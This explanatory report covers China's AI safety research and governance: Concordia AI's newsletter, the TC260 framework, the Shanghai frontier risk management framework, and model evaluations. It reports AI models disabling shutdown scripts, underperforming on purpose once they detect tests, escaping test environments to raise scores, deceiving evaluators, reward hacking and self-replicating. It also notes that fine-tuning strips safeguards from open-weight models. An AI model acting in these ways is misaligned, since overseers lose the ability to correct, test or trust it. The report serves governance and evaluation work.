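The July 2026 edition counts 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The edition identifies 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

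The spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* reports an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, and 11 key groups. Output nearly quadrupled in about two years. That probably overstates the trend a little, because it compares a six-month average with a single month, and papers tend to bunch around conference deadlines. It is also unclear how much of the growth is specific to safety. If Chinese researchers published far more papers on every branch of AI, safety's share may have risen only slightly.

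A count of papers also shows little about what companies do, because a university group can publish a method for detecting deception that no developer ever uses. The count doesn't show whether anyone can make a living from this work outside a university or a state-backed laboratory, either. EconoTimes cites the writer Nick Corvino, who argued in October 2026 that China's independent safety researchers have "basically no money" and few full-time posts to apply for. Most of the key groups are at universities, which is consistent with his view, but nobody has published figures on independent groups' funding.

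Concordia AI has a stake in one of these numbers, the output of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, because the two are partners on a risk management framework. The papers are public, however, so a sceptic could repeat the count.

### The newsletter, and writing for Chinese readers

Between reports, Concordia AI publishes an English newsletter, which Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad were writing roughly every two weeks in autumn 2026. Issue 31 came out on 29 October. The newsletter often covers narrower subjects than the Western press does. One October issue covered ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's measures against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task its developers intended.

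Many items have separate parts for background, content and "implications", so a reader who distrusts Concordia AI's interpretation can skip the last part and still learn what a regulation contains. For example, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* cites the article in China's new rules for AI companions that bans virtual partners for minors, then assesses how the rules will affect the industry.

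Concordia AI's work for Chinese readers is harder to follow from abroad. The organization posts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, where a summary of its 2025 forum appeared before the full English account. The framework it wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory probably matters more than these posts, because it gives Chinese developers a local version of the safety frameworks that Western companies publish. Its forums serve a similar purpose by having foreign specialists speak to a Chinese audience.

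### A Chinese framework in English

Wagner titled the newsletter's 23 September 2026 issue "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". The framework is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published on 14 September at the opening of the country's annual cybersecurity week. According to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee drafted it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

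The notice does not mention Trump or the United States. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 came out in 2024 and 2025, so the third was probably released on a yearly schedule rather than timed to the summit. Wagner's headline gave foreign readers a reason to care about a standards document, and it also made a domestic text look more like a diplomatic signal.

The framework is a good test of translation because TC260 supplied its own English version. The main difficulty is again 安全 (anquan), which can mean safety or security. On the cover, TC260 translates it as "security" in its own name and "safety" in the title. Inside, the English headings use "safety" for all three classes of risk.

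| Chinese term | TC260's English | What the Chinese text covers |
|---|---|---|
| 内生安全风险 | "Inherent safety risks" | Faults and weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure |
| 应用安全风险 | "Safety risks in the application of AI" | Misuse and failure in use, including agents, robots and cyberattacks |
| 衍生安全风险 | "Secondary safety risks" in one heading, "derivative safety risks" in another | Effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and AI escaping human control |

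Some entries will surprise readers who expect "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophes. TC260 lists among the inherent risks certain countries' use of technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and services. This is a complaint about American policy, and the natural English word for it would be "security". The statement of principles also begins with a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" anquan, a stock phrase of Chinese foreign policy in which Chinese diplomats translate anquan as "security".

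TC260 also warns in the framework that models may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators and hide their real abilities. It would therefore be just as wrong to translate anquan as "security" throughout and dismiss the framework as a document about censorship and rivalry. A boxed passage describes cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse after detecting a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports, not its own tests. The committee adds that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable, much the same point that the signatories in Shanghai made in 2025.

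The phrase "loss of control" can also mislead readers. TC260 uses 失控 in one of its five principles and translates it as "loss of control". In the Chinese text under that heading, the word describes an AI agent whose behaviour goes wrong. In the passage on robots, it describes a single machine malfunctioning in a setting such as an automated warehouse. The committee uses a different phrase, 脱离人类控制, for AI that escapes human control altogether. A translator who wrote "loss of control" each time would make the committee seem to be describing the same catastrophe repeatedly.

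The strength of a claim can change in translation too. In the preface, TC260 states that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively, with each improvement speeding up the next. It leaves open whether this will outpace people's ability to predict and control it, and calls for attention and vigilance. Summarizing this as "China warns that AI will escape control" would overstate the claim, and "China sees no special danger" would be even less accurate. A few lines later, the principles describe promoting AI innovation as the first priority, and in the same paragraph call for research into common rules for catastrophic risks. Quoting only one of these phrases could misrepresent Chinese policy.

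Concordia AI has no single rule for translating anquan. For this framework it used "safety", as TC260 does. In the issue on AI companions, it described another TC260 publication, a 90-page report on agents, as covering "safety and security". *AI Safety in China #26* switches between the two words within one list of the committee's priorities for 2026, from "application security" to "agent safety" to "data security". Each choice is sensible on its own, but English readers cannot see that the Chinese list repeats one word.

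Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, preserves the ambiguity between "safety" and "security" by joining the words with a slash in the title *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The slash is ugly but more accurate than choosing one word. It would particularly help evaluators, who need to know what a Chinese "safety test" covers.

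Other terms raise the same problem. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay about 智能爆发, which most English accounts translated as "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could improve itself so fast that people are left behind. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst". The essay also warned of a threat to human survival, so either translation conveys the main point, but an American reader would associate "explosion" with decades of argument that a Chinese reader might not have in mind.

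### Forums at the World AI Conference

Concordia AI supplements its written translation with in-person meetings. It has held a forum at the World AI Conference every year from 2024 to 2026.

The first forum took place on 5 July 2024, and Concordia AI (2024) published a detailed account. Bengio presented the interim findings of the international scientific report. Chinese scientists then shared panels with people from Berkeley, Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, and the French and Singaporean governments' AI efforts. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave the closing remarks.

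The session on testing had the most to do with evaluation. Tse moderated a discussion among Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading Western developers; Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the research institute under the industry ministry; Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory; Xiong Deyi of Tianjin University; and Ruimin He, Singapore's chief AI officer. Wei and Qiao described their institutions' tests. Meserole gave five pieces of advice:

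- Allow for the way small changes in a prompt alter a model's answers.
- Think carefully about how much of an evaluation to publish.
- Test whole systems and not only the model inside them.
- Test both ordinary and hostile use.
- Compare the risk with what a person could already do without the model, for example with a web search.

The advice about prompts concerns elicitation, and the last point affects how a tester interprets almost any result on biological or chemical weapons. Chinese evaluators therefore heard something useful about method, although only as principles. The panel agreed that current testing was inadequate and improvised. Meserole also wanted a "shared vocabulary", so that people in different countries would mean the same thing by words like "red-teaming". As of 2024, specialists on both sides were still asking for common definitions, which they would need before they could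 compare results.

Ya-Qin Zhang signed the Oxford demand that developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but at the Shanghai forum nine months later he proposed 10 percent. Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who also spoke there, supported a third. Zhang may have thought 10 percent a more realistic first step for Chinese companies, but a foreign reader who had seen only the Oxford text would have misunderstood what he was recommending in China.

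Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president, acknowledged that China and the United States may have expected different things from their official AI talks. Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, argued for "safety in parallel" instead of "safety by agreement". He wanted experts to discuss good practice first, because national leaders might take much longer to agree.

In 2025 Concordia AI held another public forum and co-hosted a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. According to Concordia AI, the other hosts were the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres. The participants came from Asia, Europe and the Americas and met under the Chatham House rule, so outsiders know little about what they discussed. Early warning of a dangerous capability depends on evaluation, because it requires a test that detects the capability and agreement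 on what counts as a warning.

The 2026 forum was about frontier models and agents. Bengio and Zhou returned, and the other speakers included Xue, the American science policy scholar Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. They discussed open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance. Tse told Sixth Tone, an English-language outlet in Shanghai, that he had noticed more Chinese discussion of cybersecurity and of the threat frontier models pose to critical infrastructure.

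That year Xi Jinping gave the keynote address at the conference. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of specialists' comments, describes the event as a crucial venue for Beijing to promote its model of global AI development. Concordia AI benefits from the setting, but its foreign guests also lend some prestige to a government showcase, which a few of them may not have thought much about.

None of the three forums seems to have led to a joint evaluation by Chinese and Western testers. Concordia AI used the conference to launch its own evaluation work, including the framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025 and a new version of its model-testing platform in 2026, but no Western laboratory or institute was a partner in either.

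Chinese institutions have repeatedly proposed something close to joint work. The action plan issued at the 2025 conference called for shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing. In March 2026, at the first meeting of a new group that he chairs, Zhou asked members to explore how countries could recognise one another's evaluation results, as Concordia AI reported in issue 26 of its newsletter. One of the group's vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and another from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. These appointments suit a group concerned with anquan in both senses, safety and security, but a British or American evaluator might hesitate to share the details of a cyberattack test with it.

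### Hopeful signals and official policy

A newsletter about AI safety in China tends to make the country look very active in AI safety, because it covers speeches about loss of control but few of the more numerous ones about chips, factories and jobs. Critics of this kind of reporting object that it picks out hopeful signs and presents the opinions of professors and think-tank directors as though they were state policy.

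Concordia AI's report on the 2025 conference contains an example of each. Its key takeaways include a warning about recursive self-improvement from Zheng Nanning, whom it introduces as the expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April. The report mentions further down that one slide of Zheng's talk dealt with safety and governance. The reference to the Politburo is accurate and relevant, but it gives his warning some of the authority of the body he had briefed three months earlier. Nobody outside that briefing knows whether he raised the danger there, or what the Politburo's members thought of it.

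The same report on the conference suggests that Geoffrey Hinton "likely" discussed loss of control with Chinese officials, but acknowledges that the official records do not show which risks came up. It also treats the scientists' statement in Shanghai as a sign of growing consensus among leading experts. The organisers of that dialogue chose whom to invite, so the signatures are weak evidence of what other experts think.

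Tse openly advocates a particular response from Washington. He wrote an article for Time headed "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.", which Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* lists beside an interview with him. His reporting can still be accurate, but readers should know about his advocacy.

However, the newsletter also contains a good deal of discouraging material, which suggests that Concordia AI is not trying to report only good news. In its report on the 2025 conference, Concordia AI wrote that the premier's speech offered few updates on China's safety positions, that no body had been identified to carry out the action plan, and that companies described their safety practices in generic terms. It counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance, up from 15 the year before, out of more than 100 smaller forums at the conference, and concluded that the subject's presence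 had barely changed.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought this unlikely in the near term. This is direct evidence against the impression that Chinese institutions are alarmed.

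The problem is therefore more emphasis than accuracy. Headlines and key takeaways carry the striking items, while some of the qualifications appear lower down, where a busy official may not read them. For example, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* highlighted the "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in the first version of the TC260 framework. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary on the second version looked at the remedies as well as the risks. It found that TC260 proposed little to address the danger that criminals would use open-source models to train malicious ones, beyond stronger assessment of how security flaws spread, but still thought it significant that the committee had named the danger at all. The two readings are compatible, but a reader who knew only the list of risks would expect firmer measures than TC260 had proposed.

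Independent observers mostly see China as a little further from acting on AI safety than Concordia AI's headlines suggest. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes Chinese people in the field as mainly occupied with chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that the new association meant to represent China abroad was not yet set up to run significant evaluations of its own. In *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Ding calls CAICT's tests intriguing and reports that they found high risks in Chinese models, but notes that most of the published results do not name the model. Foreign evaluators can learn from such results that a problem exists, but they cannot check it.

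Some of the disagreement arises because it is hard to tell whose opinion counts as policy. TC260's framework, written under a regulator's guidance, is better evidence of official thinking than a speech by a CAICT director, which is probably better than a professor's slide. Even Party publications are hard to interpret. Sheehan called the Qiushi essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but jacquesthibs cautions that some may read it as the journal's own view and notes that it does not call for slowing down.

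In September 2026, a foreign reader could easily have misjudged the Chinese government's position on AI safety. TC260 published its passage on recursive self-improvement mid-month, and an OpenAI researcher who had heard only about the framework might have expected Beijing to welcome a proposal to slow down together. That same month, China's foreign ministry dismissed American AI leaders' calls to slow frontier development as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). If the researcher had heard only that, they might have concluded that no one in the Chinese government worried about the technology. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that, before Anthropic released its Mythos model, Chinese leaders had put AI safety up for discussion but had not made up their minds about it.

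## The risk management framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a guide that helps AI developers decide whether a powerful model is safe enough to release, and what to do if it is not. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published it during the World AI Conference in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers. Chinese companies had very little similar domestic guidance to draw on. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from mainland China.

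The current version is 2.0, from July 2026. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, added a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It goes through version 2.0 stage by stage and adapts the steps that stop working once a developer has published a model's weights.

The version numbers are easy to confuse with those of TC260, the national standards committee, whose official AI Safety Governance Framework also had a version 2.0. Tse and colleagues seem to have mixed up TC260's versions, since they discuss version 2.0 in their text but cite version 3.0 in their reference list.

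### From a risk to a decision

The framework has six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance.

In the first stage, the developer works out what could go wrong. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory's AI45Lab project site, sorts risks into four domains by their source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders. Loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from an operator's mistake or a model's misjudgment, especially in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks come from a mismatch between AI and existing institutions, and can arise even if no single model is dangerous. Sorting risks this way helps because each domain needs different remedies. For example, checking customers' identities may stop a criminal but not a model that resists correction.

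The developer then needs thresholds. A red line is an outcome that the developer must not allow, similar to the red lines in the scientists' Beijing statement. A yellow line describes a concrete threat scenario that could lead to that outcome, and serves as an early warning. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

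The framework draws its lines using E-T-C analysis. E is the deployment environment, meaning where people use the model and under what controls. T is the threat source, and C is the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do that makes the harm possible. The same model can cross a line in one setting but not in another.

The developer analyzes risks before development, before deployment and after deployment. In the evaluation stage, it uses the results to put the model in a green, yellow or red zone, and the zone determines the response.

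| Zone | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release of the weights, with documentation and monitoring through feedback channels |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting while the developer considers releasing the weights |
| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the developer has reduced the risk | Suspension of release. If the weights are already public, only hosting platforms and other downstream parties can respond |

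The developer keeps adding safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. The last stage, governance, covers the risk committees, review boards and lines of responsibility meant to ensure that all this happens.

### A worked example: cyber offence

Suppose a developer wants to prevent criminals from using its model to shut down a city's hospitals. The threat source is a gang with modest skills, and the deployment environment is a hosted service that anyone can pay to use. The enabling capability is turning a software flaw into a working attack. Tse and colleagues would call this a bottleneck capability, because the gang may already be able to do everything else.

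The Shanghai AI Laboratory measures cyber capability with two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a server and find hidden text. In autonomous attack tests, it has to analyse a weakness and write a working exploit without help.

If the model tests below the yellow line, the developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. If it crosses the yellow line, the main measures in version 2.0 are verifying customers' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how customers deploy it. If it crosses the red line, the developer suspends the release.

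The step from test results to a zone is the hardest for an outsider to check. A yellow line describes a scenario involving particular people and circumstances, so someone has to judge whether the capabilities measured by a capture-the-flag score make that scenario realistic. Two careful teams could disagree. Tse and colleagues accept this and recommend a "holistic judgment" rather than a separate test for each factor.

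They also add a fourth factor, societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses a threshold when the other three factors together exceed what society can absorb. This makes sense in principle, since a flaw that every hospital has already patched is less dangerous. But people anywhere can download an open-weight model, and Tse and colleagues do not specify whose resilience counts. A developer that assessed only well-defended countries could conclude that its model poses much less risk.

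### When anyone can download the model

The three yellow-zone measures all require the developer to control access to the model, which it can no longer do once it publishes the weights. Many Chinese developers publish theirs, so version 2.0 alone left a large gap for the companies most likely to need the framework.

Tse and colleagues respond partly by lowering the thresholds, because a capability that would be tolerable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in an open-weight one. They observe that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, but they do not give scores or say how much lower the thresholds should be.

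The framework gives much more concrete guidance on how to elicit a model's abilities in testing than the scientists' consensus statements do. Under the framework, testers can assess a hosted model as customers will use it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. Before an open-weight release, they should tamper with the model as an attacker would, for example by retraining it on harmful material, and then test its most dangerous abilities, because ordinary questions and answers show only the minimum that an attacker could get out of it.

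The severity of the worst case depends on who tampers with the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the original developer. The groups can help each other. Once a professional team has removed the safeguards and reposted the model, ordinary users can download it.

Safeguards that developers add after the main training are weak against this. Attackers can undo safety training with a small number of harmful examples. Researchers have also defeated the leading "unlearning" methods, which try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues consider it more durable to filter hazardous material out of the training data, though a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies through a search tool.

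Tse and colleagues match the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models, so a model well below that level needs only light checks. This is reasonable if the closed models already offer everyone the same help, but they often refuse dangerous requests, and a weaker model with its safeguards removed may help an attacker more. Tse and colleagues also recognise that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

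Second, they leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, though they intend to add it if the evidence changes. An obvious objection is that nobody can shut down every copy of a downloaded model.

### Western and Chinese sources

METR (2025) found that company safety policies share several elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting deployment. The Chinese framework also has thresholds, safeguards, and conditions for stopping. Weight security is meant to prevent theft, so it is of little lasting use to a company that plans to publish its weights. Tse and colleagues therefore concentrate on data filtering, tampering tests, and staged release.

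The Chinese framework also differs from company policies because it contains recommendations for other organisations, rather than a company's commitments about its own models. Neither Concordia AI nor Shanghai AI Laboratory can make a developer stop.

Among the company policies, Meta's is particularly similar to the framework in its logic. Meta starts from threat scenarios and considers whether a model would contribute substantially to one. Both documents use threat modelling, which involves working out who might cause harm and how. The Frontier Model Forum, the association of Western developers, traces the method to cybersecurity and national security in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

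The sequence of stages also had a precedent. Five months before the Chinese framework came out, the French nonprofit SaferAI proposed a similar sequence of identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). Both frameworks draw on risk management practice from other industries, so the similarity does not show that the Chinese one was copied from SaferAI's. Researchers have also begun to judge Western companies by that practice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies on 65 criteria taken partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance.

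Some of the wording is clearly borrowed from the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. AI45Lab describes loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", and the report uses almost the same phrase. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the report's writers, so she may have been the link, but the report is public and anyone could have copied from it.

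Tse and colleagues rely heavily on Western technical research on open-weight models. They cite OpenAI's work on the worst-case risks of open models, studies of data filtering by Anthropic and others, and at least six publications co-written by the American researcher Stephen Casper, who also commented on their draft. Concordia AI discussed open-weight governance at a workshop it held with FAR.AI in Shanghai in 2026, and at another it co-hosted in Paris. This is unusually clear evidence that an intermediary adapted evaluation methods from Western laboratories for Chinese guidance.

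The Chinese contribution is clearest in the treatment of open weights. The Carnegie Endowment found that TC260 had also made open-source models a much bigger part of its second framework, because Chinese developers were releasing so many of them. Tse and colleagues take up TC260's request for model providers and open-source communities to write shared rules, warn users of risks and specify prohibited uses. They also cite China's Global AI Governance Initiative when they argue that open models help poorer countries.

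Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory did not adopt TC260's three classes of risk, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists alongside European, American and company schemes. A Chinese company that wanted to follow both frameworks would have to work out for itself how TC260's three classes correspond to their four domains.

### Testing 18 models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the first version immediately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and ten came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Thirteen were open-weight.

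| Domain | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Capture-the-flag challenges and autonomous attacks | All models green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, refusals and finding errors in laboratory protocols | Could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and other models | Most models yellow |
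| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during AI development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Copying a working version of itself to other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone |

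No model crossed a red line. The laboratory did not assign a zone for collusion because it could not assess that risk from a single model's capabilities. It also noticed that safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models.

Most of the models were yellow for persuasion, and the framework calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment for yellow models. But people could already download 13 of the 18 models, and developers could not impose controls on the downloaded copies.

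The laboratory used Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI safety institute, along with OpenCompass, a Chinese-developed platform. Chinese and British evaluators can therefore use the same tools, which makes their tests easier to compare, although they may still use different prompts or put different amounts of effort into elicitation.

The reassuring results on cyber offence are now out of date. On GAIA, a test of tasks that need several steps and tools, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2 percent, DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 50.3 percent, and Meta's largest model in the study scored 12.1 percent. Agents that often failed at such tasks were unlikely to carry out a long cyberattack alone. The laboratory also left out some of the strongest models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and all of its own models.

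The laboratory's latest version of the report is 1.5, from February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers five domains instead of seven, leaving out biological and chemical risks as well as collusion. It uses more complex cyberattack scenarios and examines how well models persuade other models. It also looks at "mis-evolution", in which agents develop in harmful directions as they add to their own memory and tools. Unlike the first version, it proposes and tests ways of reducing the risks.

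The update drops biology and chemistry, which is disappointing because the laboratory had been least sure of its results there. In 2025 it said that firmer conclusions would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment, and the update does not provide them. Concordia AI's own public tests cover later models.

### Whether developers use it

Some apparent evidence of adoption shows only endorsement. A Tsinghua University web page describes Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but names no institution. Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity site, reported that the laboratory helped to launch a set of industry commitments in July 2025, with a new section on preventing frontier risks. Signing those commitments does not show that a company uses the framework's thresholds.

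Chinese developers had been slow to publish safety policies. Some had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul in 2024, but AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of these signatories had fulfilled them. That November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) listed safety frameworks for five American companies and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

Z.ai now offers the best evidence of a change in practice. It announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compared the model with the leading American ones. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a Concordia AI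 researcher believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights.

This is what the framework recommends for a yellow-zone model, and version 2.0 had come out a month earlier. However, Tse and colleagues use the release only as an illustration. They do not say that the framework caused the delay, or which zone GLM-5.3 was in. Their open-weight companion appeared three months after the release, so Z.ai's experience may have shaped the guidance rather than the other way round. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the weights after publication, which limited the effect of the delay.

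Other developers have also become more cautious. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October 2026 that Kimi, another Chinese model, had restrictions on cyber offence. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax withheld some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model. These decisions are consistent with the framework, but a company worried about cyberattacks could easily have made them without it.

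DeepSeek has gone further in public by commissioning a safety evaluation from Concordia AI, which published the results in November 2026. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Ma reports that DeepSeek soon afterwards published a "systemic risk management policy" with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Neither the evaluation nor the policy establishes that DeepSeek used the framework's thresholds.

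The name of DeepSeek's policy may reflect the influence of European Union rules rather than the Shanghai framework. In the Shanghai framework, systemic risks come from a mismatch between AI and institutions. The European rules use "systemic risk" more broadly for the serious dangers of the most capable models, including misuse. DeepSeek's policy seems closer to the European meaning because it deals with threats from increasingly powerful models.

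## Concordia AI's public tests of Chinese and Western models

Developers that follow the Shanghai framework test their own models and decide which zone each one belongs in. Concordia AI also tests models as an outside evaluator. In late 2025 it launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a public website that initially scored models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI called the platform the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

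Concordia AI gave two reasons for building it. Developers assess their own models, but they follow no common standard and nobody outside verifies the results. Other organisations sometimes test models, but one-off tests don't show how risks change over time. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 report on 18 models had this limitation, although the laboratory later updated the report. Regular scores let readers compare DeepSeek's newest model with its previous one, or with Anthropic's.

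The platform also reached people in China who don't read English newsletters. Concordia AI listed coverage in the People's Daily and in a newspaper run by the Xinhua news agency, as well as two articles in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post.

### What the platform measures

The platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI gives each model a capability score and a safety score. Capability tests measure whether a model could do something dangerous, such as exploit a software flaw. Safety tests measure how it behaves when someone asks for harmful help or gives it a reason to lie.

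Concordia AI uses test sets published by other researchers, and most of those in its first report are American. Meta built CyberSecEval 2, Stanford researchers built CyBench, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, helped to build WMDP and MASK. Using published tests makes the platform cheaper to run and easier to check, because outsiders can download many of the same questions.

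Loss of control is the hardest of the four to test, because nobody can safely let a model try to escape human control and count how often it succeeds. Concordia AI therefore relies partly on MASK, a test of model honesty, and treats dishonesty as an early warning sign. It argues that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or mislead people about what it is doing and why. This is a sensible start, but honesty covers only part of the danger. A model could openly say that it was ignoring an instruction to stop and still get a perfect score on an honesty test.

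### How the risk index works

Concordia AI combines the two scores into a risk index, which rises with a model's capability and falls with the strength of its safeguards. The most dangerous models can give accurate help with harmful tasks and rarely refuse to. A model that answers every question about nerve agents but gets the chemistry wrong is less worrying, as is a highly capable model that almost always refuses such questions.

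To illustrate how the two scores interact, suppose the index is the capability score multiplied by the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. This simplified formula is not Concordia AI's own, which may weight the scores differently. The capability scores below are the best results on WMDP-Cyber, a test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks, at the start and end of the year before the first report. The refusal rates are invented.

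| | Capability score | Harmful requests refused | Illustrative risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 68.9 | 50% | 68.9 × 0.50 = 34.5 |
| Newer model | 88.0 | 58% | 88.0 × 0.42 = 37.0 |

The newer model refuses more often, but its index is about 7 percent higher because its gain in capability outweighs the increase in refusals. It would have to refuse about 61 percent of harmful requests to keep the index at the older model's level.

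Whether the newer model is more dangerous depends on who is using it. Someone who gives up after one refusal will get less out of it than out of the older model. But a patient attacker who keeps rephrasing the question will eventually get an answer from either model, and the newer model's answer will be better.

Very different models can also have the same index. In this example, a weak model that scores 20 for capability and refuses nothing has an index of 20, as does a model that scores 100 and refuses 80 percent of harmful requests. Concordia AI helps readers tell such models apart by also identifying a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Both of these models could be on it, the first because it refuses nothing and the second because it is so capable, and their separate scores would show the difference.

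An index is also not a probability, so a 31 percent rise in the cyber index would not mean 31 percent more attacks, or even 31 percent more help for an attacker. A model that knows nothing can still score above zero on some of the underlying tests. The WMDP questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing alone would score about 25.

### The first report

The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Models released in the previous year had raised the highest risk index in all four domains, by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for cyber offence and 17 percent for chemical risks.

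These figures are for what Concordia AI calls the cumulative maximum, which can never fall. If one company released a high-risk model and every other company then improved, the figure would not change. The cumulative maximum is a fair measure of what attackers can get hold of, since they can choose the worst model available, but it is a poor measure of whether the industry as a whole is becoming more careful.

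The results on individual tests are more informative.

| Test | What it measures | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval 2, exploitation test | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Capture-the-flag challenges | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
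| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshooting biological protocols | Four models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, cloning scenarios | Working through DNA cloning experiments | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, sequence questions | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model scored 71.5, against 79 for people |
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused more than 80% of requests, and 35% refused fewer than half |
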